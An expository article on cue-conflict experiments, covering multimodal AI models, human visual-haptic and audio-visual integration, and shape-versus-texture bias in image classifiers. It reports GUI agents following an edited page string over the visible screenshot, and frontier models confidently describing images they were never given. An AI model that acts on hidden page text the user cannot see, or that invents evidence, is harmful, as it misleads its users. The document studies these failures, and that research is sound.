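# Cue-conflict experiments: finding which input a multimodal model acts on

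## Why agreeing inputs hide what a model uses

A cue-conflict experiment tests which input a system's answer depends on. The experimenter takes two inputs that normally agree, makes them support different answers, keeps everything else fixed, and checks which of the two the answer matches. A cue is any piece of information in the input that bears on the answer. A channel is a route by which information reaches the model, such as an image or a passage of text, and one channel can carry several cues. Cue-conflict experiments come from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies the method to AI models by giving them two cues that indicate slightly different values for the same quantity, then using the answer to work out how much each cue influenced it.

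Cue-conflict experiments are useful because, when a model's inputs agree, its answer doesn't show which one it used. Suppose a web agent, a model that operates a browser for a user, receives a page with a highlighted button that reads "Reservations". The word reaches the model both as pixels in a screenshot and as text in the page's code. Someone asks what the button says, and the model correctly answers "Reservations". It could have produced that answer by reading the pixels, copying the text, combining the two, or guessing from what buttons on such pages usually say.

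In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the string to "Budget Truck" but left the screenshot unchanged. The agent had answered "Reservations" when given only the screenshot, but now it answered "Budget Truck". All seven models in the study made the same kind of switch on some pages.

Collecting more correct answers on agreeing inputs doesn't help, because each answer is ambiguous in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use advice from multimodal systems, points out that task accuracy doesn't show which input a prediction came from, and that networks trained on several channels often rely on whichever is easier to learn. Standard benchmarks contain many items that can be answered from more than one input. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) labels an item redundant when human annotators can pick the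 right option from the image without the question, and also from the question without the image. In one example, the answer can be found from a pest's appearance in the picture, or from the wording of the question combined with some general knowledge. Even an improvement in accuracy is ambiguous. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) notes that a model can get better at questions about sound because the video happens to push it toward the right answer.

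### What the models take in and put out

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input. It usually turns every input into tokens, small units that the network handles as lists of numbers, and puts them all in one sequence. According to *Understand and count tokens*, part of Google's Gemini documentation, a token covers about four characters of text, a small image counts as 258 tokens, and a second of audio counts as 32. The word "Reservations" is therefore about three tokens in the page's code but a small part of several hundred in the screenshot.

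The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one model processes its inputs. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 250,000, an audio encoder turns about every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token, and a vision encoder handles images and video frames. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) explains that the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni receives a video with a soundtrack as alternating blocks, with the image tokens for a short stretch of time followed by the sound tokens for the same stretch. The network then computes its output from the whole sequence. Tokens draw on other tokens at every layer, so information from the picture and the text mixes well before the model answers, and the answer doesn't show which input it came from.

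A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces actions that control a robot. *AdaVLA* (2026) writes a VLA as a policy p(A | o). The observation o contains the camera images, a language instruction and the robot's current state, and the output A is a block of H successive actions, each made of D numbers. RT-2, an early VLA, expressed its actions as text tokens, while the later π0 starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a continuous movement, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026). A current example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which can control robots ranging from two-armed machines to full humanoids.

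A GUI agent operates software through its graphical interface. Google's *Computer use* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the model receives screenshots and outputs mouse clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's developer documentation describes this arrangement and a second one, in which the model receives the page's text and a list of its elements by role and label, such as a button labeled "Create badge". This textual description of the screen is the structure channel. It is usually the DOM (document object model, the browser's tree of page elements) or an accessibility tree, the version that screen readers use. Many agents receive it alongside the screenshot. Some agents output the screen coordinate to click, and others output an element's number in the list.

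### The basic design

With two channels, five conditions are enough to separate most of the explanations for a correct answer.

| Condition | Screenshot | Page's code | What the condition checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Reservations | Reservations | Can the model do the task? |
| Conflict | Reservations | Budget Truck | Which channel does the answer match? |
| Screenshot alone | Reservations | absent | Can the model read the image? |
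| Code alone | absent | Reservations | Can the model read the code? |
| Neither informative | button covered | absent | What does the model guess? |

Zhang and colleagues use all five conditions, plus a few controls. The two conditions with only one channel are the single-channel baselines. The last condition measures the knowledge prior, which is what the model would answer from training alone, without evidence about this particular button.

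The main score is a channel's following rate, which is the share of conflict trials on which the model's answer matches that channel. For each trial, let a be the value in the screenshot, b the value in the code and y the model's answer. The screenshot's following rate is the fraction of the N trials with y = a, and the code's is the fraction with y = b. The two rates can add up to less than one, since a model can also refuse or give a third answer.

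Here are invented counts for three models on 100 items with four options each. All rows except conflict show the number of correct answers.

| Condition | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Conflict: matches screenshot | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Conflict: matches code | 96 | 96 | 7 |
| Conflict: matches neither | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Screenshot alone | 25 | 92 | 92 |
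| Code alone | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Neither informative | 25 | 25 | 25 |

An ordinary benchmark contains only the agreement row, where the three models have identical scores. The conflict rows distinguish Z, which follows the screenshot, from X and Y, which both follow the code. Only the screenshot-alone row separates X from Y. X scores 25 there, the same as with no evidence, so it cannot read the image and follows the code because it has nothing else to use. Y reads 92 of the 100 screenshots correctly but follows the code when the two disagree. Better vision would therefore help X but not Y.

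Counting only the items that a model read correctly from the screenshot combines the two measurements into one score, but that score doesn't show whether the model can read the screenshot or was guessing. It works for Y, whose rate is 97% if it follows the code on 89 of its 92 correctly read items. But X's 25 "correctly read" items are all lucky guesses, and if it follows the code on 24 of them, its rate is 96%. The combined score therefore needs to be reported with the baseline and the no-evidence row, which shows how much of the baseline is luck.

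In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran most of this design on four VLMs, with a picture and a passage of text as the channels. The models were right on 82 to 87% of items with the image alone, 86 to 88% with the text alone, and 94 to 96% when the two agreed. Under conflict, the answer matched the image on only 30 to 47% of items and the text on 42 to 57%. All four models could therefore read both channels well. Their scores on agreeing inputs were within two points of each other and did not show that, under conflict, Qwen3 would follow the image slightly more often than the text while the other three followed the text clearly more often.

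Pan and colleagues also define conflict by the model's own answers, so that two channels conflict when the model's most probable answer from the image alone differs from its most probable answer from the text alone. This is stricter than the experimenter's definition. For Model X above, "Reservations" against "Budget Truck" meets only the experimenter's definition, because the screenshot never supported any answer.

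Conditions vary between studies, depending on the question. *Words or Vision* (2025), an earlier study of VLMs, paired images with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. The irrelevant text shows how much adding any text changes the answer, regardless of its content.

Even for a single-channel baseline, the experimenter has to decide what to tell the model about the missing channel. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. Accuracy was markedly higher than when the prompt acknowledged the absence and told the model to guess. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) instead removes the withheld input from the task description, so the prompt never refers to something the model did not get. This avoids giving the model a false premise, but it changes the wording of the prompt as well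 as the input.

### Why a change to one channel is causal evidence

If a model's answer matched the code on each of a million ordinary pages, it would also match the screenshot on every one, because the browser draws the screen from the code. These matches therefore can't show which input the model used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a similar example with a barometer. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the two occur together, but setting the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. A correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B or a third thing causing both.

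An intervention can separate the two. The encyclopedia defines an intervention as a "surgical" change to one variable, such that any resulting change in the outcome comes about only through that variable. The edit to the button's string is meant to be such a change. Zhang and colleagues write the answer as a function g(P, S) of the pixels P and the structure S, and decode without random sampling. If g(Reservations, Reservations) = Reservations and g(Reservations, Budget Truck) = Budget Truck, then only S has changed, and that change produced the change in the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set the same requirement for research on the internals of language models. To test whether a model handles sentiment separately from topic, researchers need cases in which one varies and the other stays fixed.

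Editing an input can give misleading results in two ways. First, the model may react to traces of the editing, such as a slightly wrong font, rather than to the new word. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the screen with its content unchanged, and the answers stayed correct every time. Second, a model with a strong prior for a particular answer, such as "Budget Truck", would give that answer whichever input contained it. Experimenters can test for this by reversing the roles, with "Budget Truck" on the screen and "Reservations" in the code. A model that follows the code will then switch to "Reservations" instead of repeating "Budget Truck".

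The result is a causal claim about the tested pages, prompts and edits. Joshi and colleagues rightly insist that an effect under the tested conditions does not guarantee the same effect under new ones.

A model's account of which input it used can be wrong. Asadi and colleagues found that frontier models, given no image, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* asks models which input they used and rightly checks their replies against what happens when an input is missing. Self-reports can still be useful. In the GUI study, the frontier model never cited the pixels as its evidence when its answer had followed the code, though it took a conflict test to find this out. Attribution methods, which divide the credit for an answer among parts of the input, can also mislead. Scores computed for each channel in isolation can suggest joint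 reliance where, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, there is little.

### Can read, needs, follows, should follow

Papers on multimodal models often slide between four questions that call for different measurements.

Comparing the single-channel baseline with the no-evidence condition shows whether a model can read a channel. A good baseline does not mean that the model will use the channel when others are present. The audio-visual study found that when the model received sound and video together, the evidence needed to answer a question often contributed too little, even though it was available to the model.

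To test whether a model needs an input, researchers can remove it and measure the remaining accuracy, which is often high. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks of visual understanding and found that the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. The team also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays removed, and it beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average. The team takes this as a reason to doubt the visual reasoning of current models in general. It seems safer to conclude only that most of these questions can be answered without the picture, which is a fact about the questions at least as much as about the models. A model that can do without a picture may still follow it when it is there. The four VLMs in *Beyond Modality Preference* answered 86 to 88% of items from text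 alone, so they seldom needed the image, but their answers still matched the image on 30 to 47% of conflict trials.

Which channel wins a disagreement is what the following rate measures, and nothing else in the design can stand in for it.

Counting a model's answers can't settle which input it should follow. That requires an outside standard, which the prompt or the application sometimes supplies. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) showed models a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said, so each question had one right answer. Pan and colleagues give two examples where the application sets the standard: in a diagnosis, a scan should outrank the patient's metadata, and in a self-driving car, what the cameras show should outrank a risky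 navigation instruction. When a model gets a picture and a sentence with no further context, it is hard to say that following the sentence is a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues stipulate that the pixels are correct because a human user sees the pixels. They support this choice with two further tests. In the first, people who received the same screenshots and code followed the conflicting code only 3% of the time. In the second, the experimenters blurred the button until nobody could read it and left the code truthful. Accuracy rose from 54 and 59% with the blurred image alone to 95 and 100% with the code added. Following the code is the right policy when the button is unreadable. The criticism of the models is that they also follow it when the screen is legible.

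## How people combine senses that disagree

In 1964, the psychologists Rock and Victor asked people to hold a 25 mm plastic square through a silk cloth while looking at it through a lens that made it appear about half its size. The cloth hid their fingers, and they noticed nothing unusual. They then chose a match from a set of squares they could touch but not see, and the average match measured 16.2 mm. On trials with sight alone, people judged the square to be 15.8 mm, so they seemed to have relied almost entirely on sight when the two senses disagreed.

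The cue weight puts a number on this. It is how far the judgment moves from the felt size toward the seen size, as a share of the distance between them:

visual weight = (match − felt size) / (seen size − felt size)

Here the weight is (16.2 − 25) / (15.8 − 25), or about 0.96. A weight of 1 would mean that people relied only on sight, and 0 that they relied only on touch.

Rock and Victor's conclusion that vision wins conflicts over size in general turned out to be too strong. Hershberger and Misceo (1996), in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*, pointed out that Rock and Victor's participants may never have paid attention to how big the square felt, and could have used the hidden squares just to match what they remembered seeing. In their own experiments, 72 students examined squares that averaged 50 mm but looked half that size, knowing that they would have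 to judge the size. Students who picked a match by touch leaned toward the felt size, and students who picked one by sight leaned toward the seen size. Eight of them learned which kind of match to make only after examining each square, and they still averaged 43.2 mm by touch and 34.6 mm by sight. The method of answering therefore changes the measured weight of each sense, and an experimenter can easily mistake that effect for a fact about the senses themselves.

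Heller blurred people's vision and reported in 1983 that touch then dominated their judgments of shape. This suggested that which sense dominates depends on how good each sense's information is at the time. Statisticians already had a rule for combining measurements of unequal quality.

### The reliability-weighting rule

Suppose vision gives a reading xᵥ of some quantity, and touch gives a reading xₜ. Each reading is right on average but has a random error, with variances σᵥ² and σₜ², and the two errors are independent. The observer forms a weighted average:

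ŝ = w·xᵥ + (1 − w)·xₜ

The weights add up to one, so ŝ is also right on average, whatever the value of w. Its variance does depend on w:

Var(ŝ) = w²σᵥ² + (1 − w)²σₜ²

To find the smallest variance, set the derivative with respect to w to zero. That gives wσᵥ² = (1 − w)σₜ², and therefore

w = σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²) = (1/σᵥ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²)

A cue's reliability is the inverse of its error variance, so each cue's weight is its own reliability divided by the total reliability of all the cues. Putting this w back into the variance gives

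σ² = σᵥ²σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²), or equivalently 1/σ² = 1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²

The reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the cues' reliabilities, so even a poor second cue improves the estimate slightly. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the observer has no prior expectation, ŝ is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value that makes the two readings most probable.

For example, suppose a person estimates a block's height as 10 cm by sight, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and as 11 cm by touch, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The reliabilities are 1/1² = 1 for vision and 1/2² = 0.25 for touch, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 11 = 10.2 cm. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 cm, slightly lower than the 1 cm for vision alone. A plain average of the two estimates would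 have a standard deviation of 1.12 cm, which is worse than using vision alone.

If fogged glasses raised vision's standard deviation to 4 cm, the weights would swap to 0.2 for vision and 0.8 for touch, and the estimate would move to 10.8 cm. Someone who saw only the estimates might conclude that vision dominates in the first case and touch in the second, even though the observer applied the same rule both times.

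The rule predicts the precision of people's answers as well as their average, and precision is the more demanding test. An observer who used only vision on 80% of trials and only touch on the other 20% would also average 10.2 cm, but their answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.33 cm, which is larger than with vision alone. To reach the predicted 0.89 cm, an observer has to combine both readings on every trial.

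### Testing the rule on people

Ernst and Banks published the best-known test in 2002. Four people judged the height of a simulated horizontal bar about 55 mm tall. They saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and felt it between thumb and index finger through two motorized devices that pushed back where its edges should be. The experimenters could make the seen height less certain by scattering the dots in depth.

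The experimenters first measured each sense alone by having people pick the taller of two bars. People detected the difference on 84% of trials when it was about 8.5% of the bar's height by touch, 4% by sight with clean dots, and 20% by sight with the noisiest dots. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of each sense's error, so the experimenters could use them to predict the weights. The predicted visual weight is 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82, for clean dots and about 0.15 for the noisiest dots.

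In the conflict trials, the seen and felt heights of one bar differed by up to 6 mm. People compared it with a bar whose seen and felt heights agreed, and the experimenters found the height at which the two seemed equal. If a bar looks 58 mm tall, feels 52 mm tall and seems equal to an ordinary bar of 56.9 mm, the visual weight is (56.9 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 0.82. As the noise increased, people went from relying mostly on sight to relying mostly on touch, and the measured weights were close to the predictions. People were also better at telling heights apart with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have reset the weights during the one second that each bar was present.

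Ernst and Banks sketched a simple way the brain could weight each sense by its reliability without calculating variances. In their sketch, each nerve cell in a row responds most strongly to a particular height, and a noisier view produces a broader peak of activity along the row. Multiplying the activity from vision by the activity from touch, cell by cell, gives a new peak closer to the narrower of the two. The result behaves like a reliability-weighted average, although no cell represents a weight.

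Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, applied the rule to the illusion that a voice comes from a puppet's mouth. Six observers judged which of two events was further to the left. Each event was a brief blob of light with a simultaneous click. In the conflict events, the blob was up to 5° to one side of center and the click equally far to the other. One observer, whose results they report in detail, located the click alone with an error of about 6°, and blobs with errors ranging from about 1° for the smallest to about 20° for the largest.

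The table shows the weights that follow from the single-sense errors in the two experiments, at the extremes of visual quality.

| Experiment | Visual display | Error by sight | Error by the other sense | Predicted visual weight | Where judgments fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ernst and Banks | Clean dots | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm (touch) | 0.82 | Near the seen height |
| Ernst and Banks | Noisiest dots | 11 mm | 4.7 mm (touch) | 0.15 | Near the felt height |
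| Alais and Burr | 4° blob | 1° | 6° (hearing) | 0.97 | Near the blob |
| Alais and Burr | 64° blob | 20° | 6° (hearing) | 0.08 | Near the click |

With medium blobs, people placed the event about halfway between blob and click. At the blob size where sight and hearing were most evenly matched, having both senses improved the group's precision over the single-sense average by a factor of 1.425, compared with a predicted 1.414. For most individual observers, the improvement over their better sense was too small to distinguish from measurement error. The observers, one of whom was an author, had also trained extensively on the sound task, so the result is better evidence about practiced people than about people in general.

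Sound captured sight only because the experimenters blurred the blobs so much that they were harder to locate than the clicks. The blobs had to be about 60° wide when the click's location came from a single cue, the difference in arrival time between the ears. Alais and Burr estimate that with natural hearing about 10° of blur would be enough. That would still be a gross distortion of normal vision, which explains why people rarely notice sound capturing sight.

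### Why the conflicts are small

The method of measuring weights with small conflicts came from research on depth perception. In *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, Young, Landy and Maloney (1993) studied two depth cues within vision, the change in a surface's texture across an image and the surface's motion. Perturbation analysis starts with a display in which the cues agree, shifts one cue slightly, and measures how far the perceived depth shifts.

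Suppose texture and motion both indicate a depth of 10 cm. The experimenter changes the texture so that it indicates 11 cm and leaves the motion alone. If the surface now looks as deep as an ordinary one of 10.3 cm, texture has a weight of 0.3. Changing only the motion gives the weight of motion. If perceived depth is a weighted average, the two weights should add up to one. Young and colleagues' results fitted a weighted average, and adding noise to one cue shifted weight to the other.

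The shift has to be small because the weights describe a particular scene. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, discuss two properties of human vision that make large shifts hard to interpret. First, vision adjusts the weights to the scene, so an edit that changes the scene a lot can change the weights the experimenter wants to measure. Second, vision is robust in the statistical sense, meaning that it gives less weight to a cue that disagrees badly with the others. A large conflict may therefore show how people treat a cue that seems broken, which may differ from how they treat the same cue in ordinary life.

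Ernst and Banks kept their conflicts to about 11% of the bar's height, and none of their four participants noticed any. Small conflicts require many trials because the effect is about the size of people's ordinary errors. Alais and Burr ran 250 trials for each condition. Small conflicts also require a quantity that can vary by degrees. A button's label can't be halfway between "Reservations" and "Budget Truck", for example, so many of the tests on AI models are large conflicts by this standard.

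### When the conflict is large

A weighted average makes sense only if both readings are of the same thing. If a flash appears on the left and a bang comes from the right, the best estimate of the bang's location is probably not between the two. An observer has to consider whether the flash and the bang have a common source before averaging them.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built this question into a model. The observer starts with a prior probability p that a flash and a sound share a source. Let L₁ be the probability of the two sensed positions if there is one source, and L₂ their probability if there are two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a common source is then

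P = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂)

L₁ falls quickly as the sensed positions move apart, because a single source could produce distant readings only through a large error. The observer then estimates the sound's position by averaging over both possibilities:

estimate = P × (fused estimate) + (1 − P) × (estimate from sound alone)

The fused estimate weights the senses by reliability, as before. But P depends on the readings, so the influence of vision changes with the size of the conflict, and no single cue weight can describe it.

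To test the model, Körding and colleagues played short bursts of noise and showed short flashes at five positions from 10° left to 10° right. Nineteen people reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the sound. The reported position of the sound shifted toward the flash, but by a smaller share of the distance when the two were farther apart. The model explained 97% of the variance in the responses with four fitted parameters. A model that always fuses the senses explained 56% and predicted a much larger shift than people reported. The average fitted errors were about 2° for sight and 9° for hearing, which would give vision a weight of about 0.95 if people always fused the two.

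The fitted prior for a common source was only 0.28. With these average values, Bayes' rule gives a 39% probability of a common source when both signals seem to come from straight ahead, and about 8% when one seems to come from 10° to the left and the other from 10° to the right. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 article surveying the behavioral evidence, describes a gradual change from fusing the signals to separating them, with partial integration at intermediate distances.

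Causal inference may also explain Hershberger and Misceo's results. Their squares looked half as big as they felt, a much larger conflict than any Ernst and Banks used. The students in Hershberger and Misceo's study gave two different answers about the same object, each pulled partway toward the other sense, as the model predicts for an observer who is unsure whether to fuse the two signals.

In an earlier experiment that Körding and colleagues reanalyzed, people pointed to a sound and also reported whether it had the same cause as a flash. When they reported two causes, they pointed slightly away from the flash, as if it had repelled the sound. The model explains this without repulsion. Suppose the flash is 5° to the right and the sound is straight ahead. On trials when the person hears the sound too far to the right, it seems close to the flash and they report one cause. The remaining trials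 are mostly those when they heard it too far to the left, so the average of those trials lies to the left of the true position. Any conflict experiment that sorts trials by the participant's own judgment before measuring a cue's influence can have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that the brain keeps the separate and fused estimates at the same time. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people's brains during a similar task. Activity in visual and auditory areas matched separate estimates of location. Activity in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, a later stage of processing, matched a fused estimate. Only activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus matched an estimate that took the probability of a common source into account.

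Sometimes a conflict produces a perception that matches neither cue. In 1976 McGurk and MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba" onto a film of a person saying "ga", and most adults heard "da", a result now called the McGurk effect. A speaker makes "ba" with the lips, "ga" at the back of the mouth and "da" in between, so "da" is a reasonable compromise. An experimenter who counted only answers matching the voice or the lips would get a following rate of zero for both cues from these listeners, even though they had used both. Answers that match neither cue are therefore worth examining before counting them as errors.

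### Where people depart from the rule

Some experiments find people further from the ideal. In 2003 Battaglia and colleagues also set vision against hearing in a location task, adding noise to the visual signal. Participants relied on vision more than its reliability justified, and the researchers needed a modified Bayesian model to account for the results.

Alais and Burr suggest several reasons why their findings differed from those of Battaglia's team. Battaglia's team always displaced vision in one direction and sound in the other, so participants could have gradually recalibrated one sense against the other, which would have hidden part of the conflict. Alais and Burr had also encouraged their observers to attend to the sound by asking them to imagine a ball hitting the screen. They admit they can't tell which difference mattered, if any did. Battaglia's team did not report precision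 with both senses present, so it is unclear whether their participants merged the two signals at all. But an untrained preference for vision seems at least as plausible an explanation as an experimental artifact, since people normally have good reason to trust their eyes about location.

People may also weight a cue by how reliable it seems, which can differ from how reliable it is. Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, separated the two with displays of moving dots. "High-energy" displays had half of the dots moving in one direction and about 30 to 45% in the opposite direction. "Low-energy" displays had a quarter moving in one direction and few or none in the opposite direction. When 99 participants judged direction from the dots alone, they were less accurate but more confident on the high-energy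 displays.

The participants then judged whether a sound was moving left or right. They were told to ignore the dots on the screen, but the dots still influenced their judgments. The high-energy dots had an average weight of 0.29 and the low-energy dots 0.20, so the less accurate cue had more influence. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the internal evidence. High-energy displays produce more extreme impressions of motion in both directions, and extreme impressions both make people confident and shift their combined judgments further.

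The raw effect of conflict is less clear than the weights. Participants judged the sound more accurately when the dots agreed with it than when they disagreed, and this difference was larger for the low-energy dots (0.80) than for the high-energy dots (0.61), measured in d′, which reflects how well people tell two stimuli apart. The weights also account for how well people could judge each kind of dots alone, and the high-energy dots carried less usable information about direction. Their weight can therefore be higher even though it mattered less whether they agreed with the sound. Researchers encounter the same distinction between a cue's strength and its weight when they fit the reliability rule to vision-language models.

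Since the task was to ignore the dots, the ideal weight for them was zero in both conditions. The experiment therefore shows which irrelevant signals people fail to ignore. It does not show whether confidence also sets the weights when both cues are relevant, as Gao and colleagues expect. *When in Doubt, Touch Is More Convincing Than Vision* (2026) does report misplaced trust in a sense, but in a different kind of task. People compared the lengths of two bars and could recheck them by sight or by touch. They chose touch more often when the lengths seemed closer, although touching made them no more accurate than looking again.

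## Shape against texture within one image

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the pattern of its fur, and a network that labels it "cat" could be using either. Some evidence suggested that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers in the 2010s, relied on texture. They could still classify images after researchers scrambled the shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture. Most researchers at the time nevertheless assumed that CNNs combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

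Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, brought cue conflict into machine vision to settle the question. CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but this may have been because they had trained only on photographs and the drawings looked too unfamiliar. The team therefore made images that stay closer to photographs and combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

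### How the benchmark works

The images come from style transfer, an algorithm that combines a content image, such as a photo of a cat, with a style image, such as a close-up of elephant skin. A trained network detects small patterns, called features, at each location in both images. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features at each location resemble those in the cat photo, which preserves the cat's outline. It also adjusts them so that features occur together as often across the whole image as they do in the elephant skin. This second measure ignores location, so the elephant skin texture covers the background as well as the cat.

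Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, clock and bottle. They started with 48 textures and 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds. For objects without a distinctive surface, the texture image showed many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. All four CNNs in the study classified every source image correctly. The researchers then made five mixed images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, which leaves 1,200 images with a real conflict.

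Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs had learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photos, and the researchers translated their answers into the same 16 categories. If s answers match the shape and t match the texture, then

shape bias = s / (s + t)

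People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The CNNs scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50's top answer for an image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

The cause seems to be mostly the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show whole shapes, still has the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues made a training set called Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet photo the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on it was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79%, and its shape bias on the conflict images rose from 22% to 81%.

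This network was also more robust to almost every kind of image distortion except blur. Another version, trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photos, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard one (76.7% against 76.1%). Results like these made high shape bias seem like a goal for vision research, and researchers still use the benchmark that way. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, reports that training with language shifts image classifiers toward shape, and suggests that it helps them learn more abstract and global representations.

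### Faults in the images

Mixing two images can make one of the cues hard to recognize. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point to a keyboard that is barely visible under elephant skin and a bear that can't be seen under clocks. They asked 88 people to classify images by shape or by texture, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. On the original benchmark, kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture.

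Because the score for texture was low, some of the 95.9% may come from textures that people couldn't recognize. If people often can't tell what the texture is, they will answer with the shape even if they have no general preference for it, as the reliability-weighting rule predicts. The same problem affects a control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and pick the texture. People still often picked the shape, which the team took as a sign that shape is very hard to ignore. Unclear images explain the CNNs' results less well, since people could usually recognize the shapes in the same images.

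The shape and texture cues also overlap, since a texture made of bottles contains the outlines of bottles. Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognized each category in the conflict images and in pure drawings. Recognition of the "shape" cue correlated with recognition of edge drawings but not of silhouettes, and even recognition of the "texture" cue correlated with the shape measures. Style transfer separates content from style using a network's internal features, which may not match what people mean by shape and texture.

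*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons, which show an object's outline and may have nudged them toward shape. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the image than the shape does. A CNN adds up local evidence from across the image, so it may follow the texture just because there is more of it.

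In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran 86 networks on a version of the benchmark with texture only inside the object's outline and a blank background. Although the outlines were unchanged, shape bias rose substantially across the networks, about as much as it does with training on stylized images. Geirhos and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where the CNNs' texture bias was weaker for silhouettes filled with texture on a white background. A good part of the original texture bias therefore reflects how much of the picture the texture covered.

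### Faults in the score

The shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The table adds a hypothetical model before and after a change in its training.

| Model | Matches shape | Matches texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
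| A | 8% | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| C, before | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| C, after | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |

Model A can barely recognize anything in these images. Model C has become worse at recognizing shapes, but its shape bias has gone up because it has lost even more of its ability to recognize textures.

Kim and colleagues tested ResNets after storing their internal numbers with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. On the old benchmark, shape bias rose as precision fell, so the more damaged networks looked more like people. On the team's own test, the networks got worse at recognizing both shape and texture.

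The set of permitted answers also changes the result. Suppose an image has a cat's shape, and a model ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second. If "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, the model gets credit for recognizing the cat. Kim and colleagues report that CNNs trained on ImageNet averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture when any answer counted, and 20% and 30% when only a preselected set did. By the usual formula, these averages give the same networks, on the same images, a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

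Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 20 categories, ten that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. There are 300 images for each, and people inspected every generated cue. Kappa rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score for each image is 1 divided by the correct category's position in the model's full ranking of answers. A model's shape sensitivity is its average score over all the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average over all the texture images. A model that ranks the right shape first, second and fourth on three images has a shape sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

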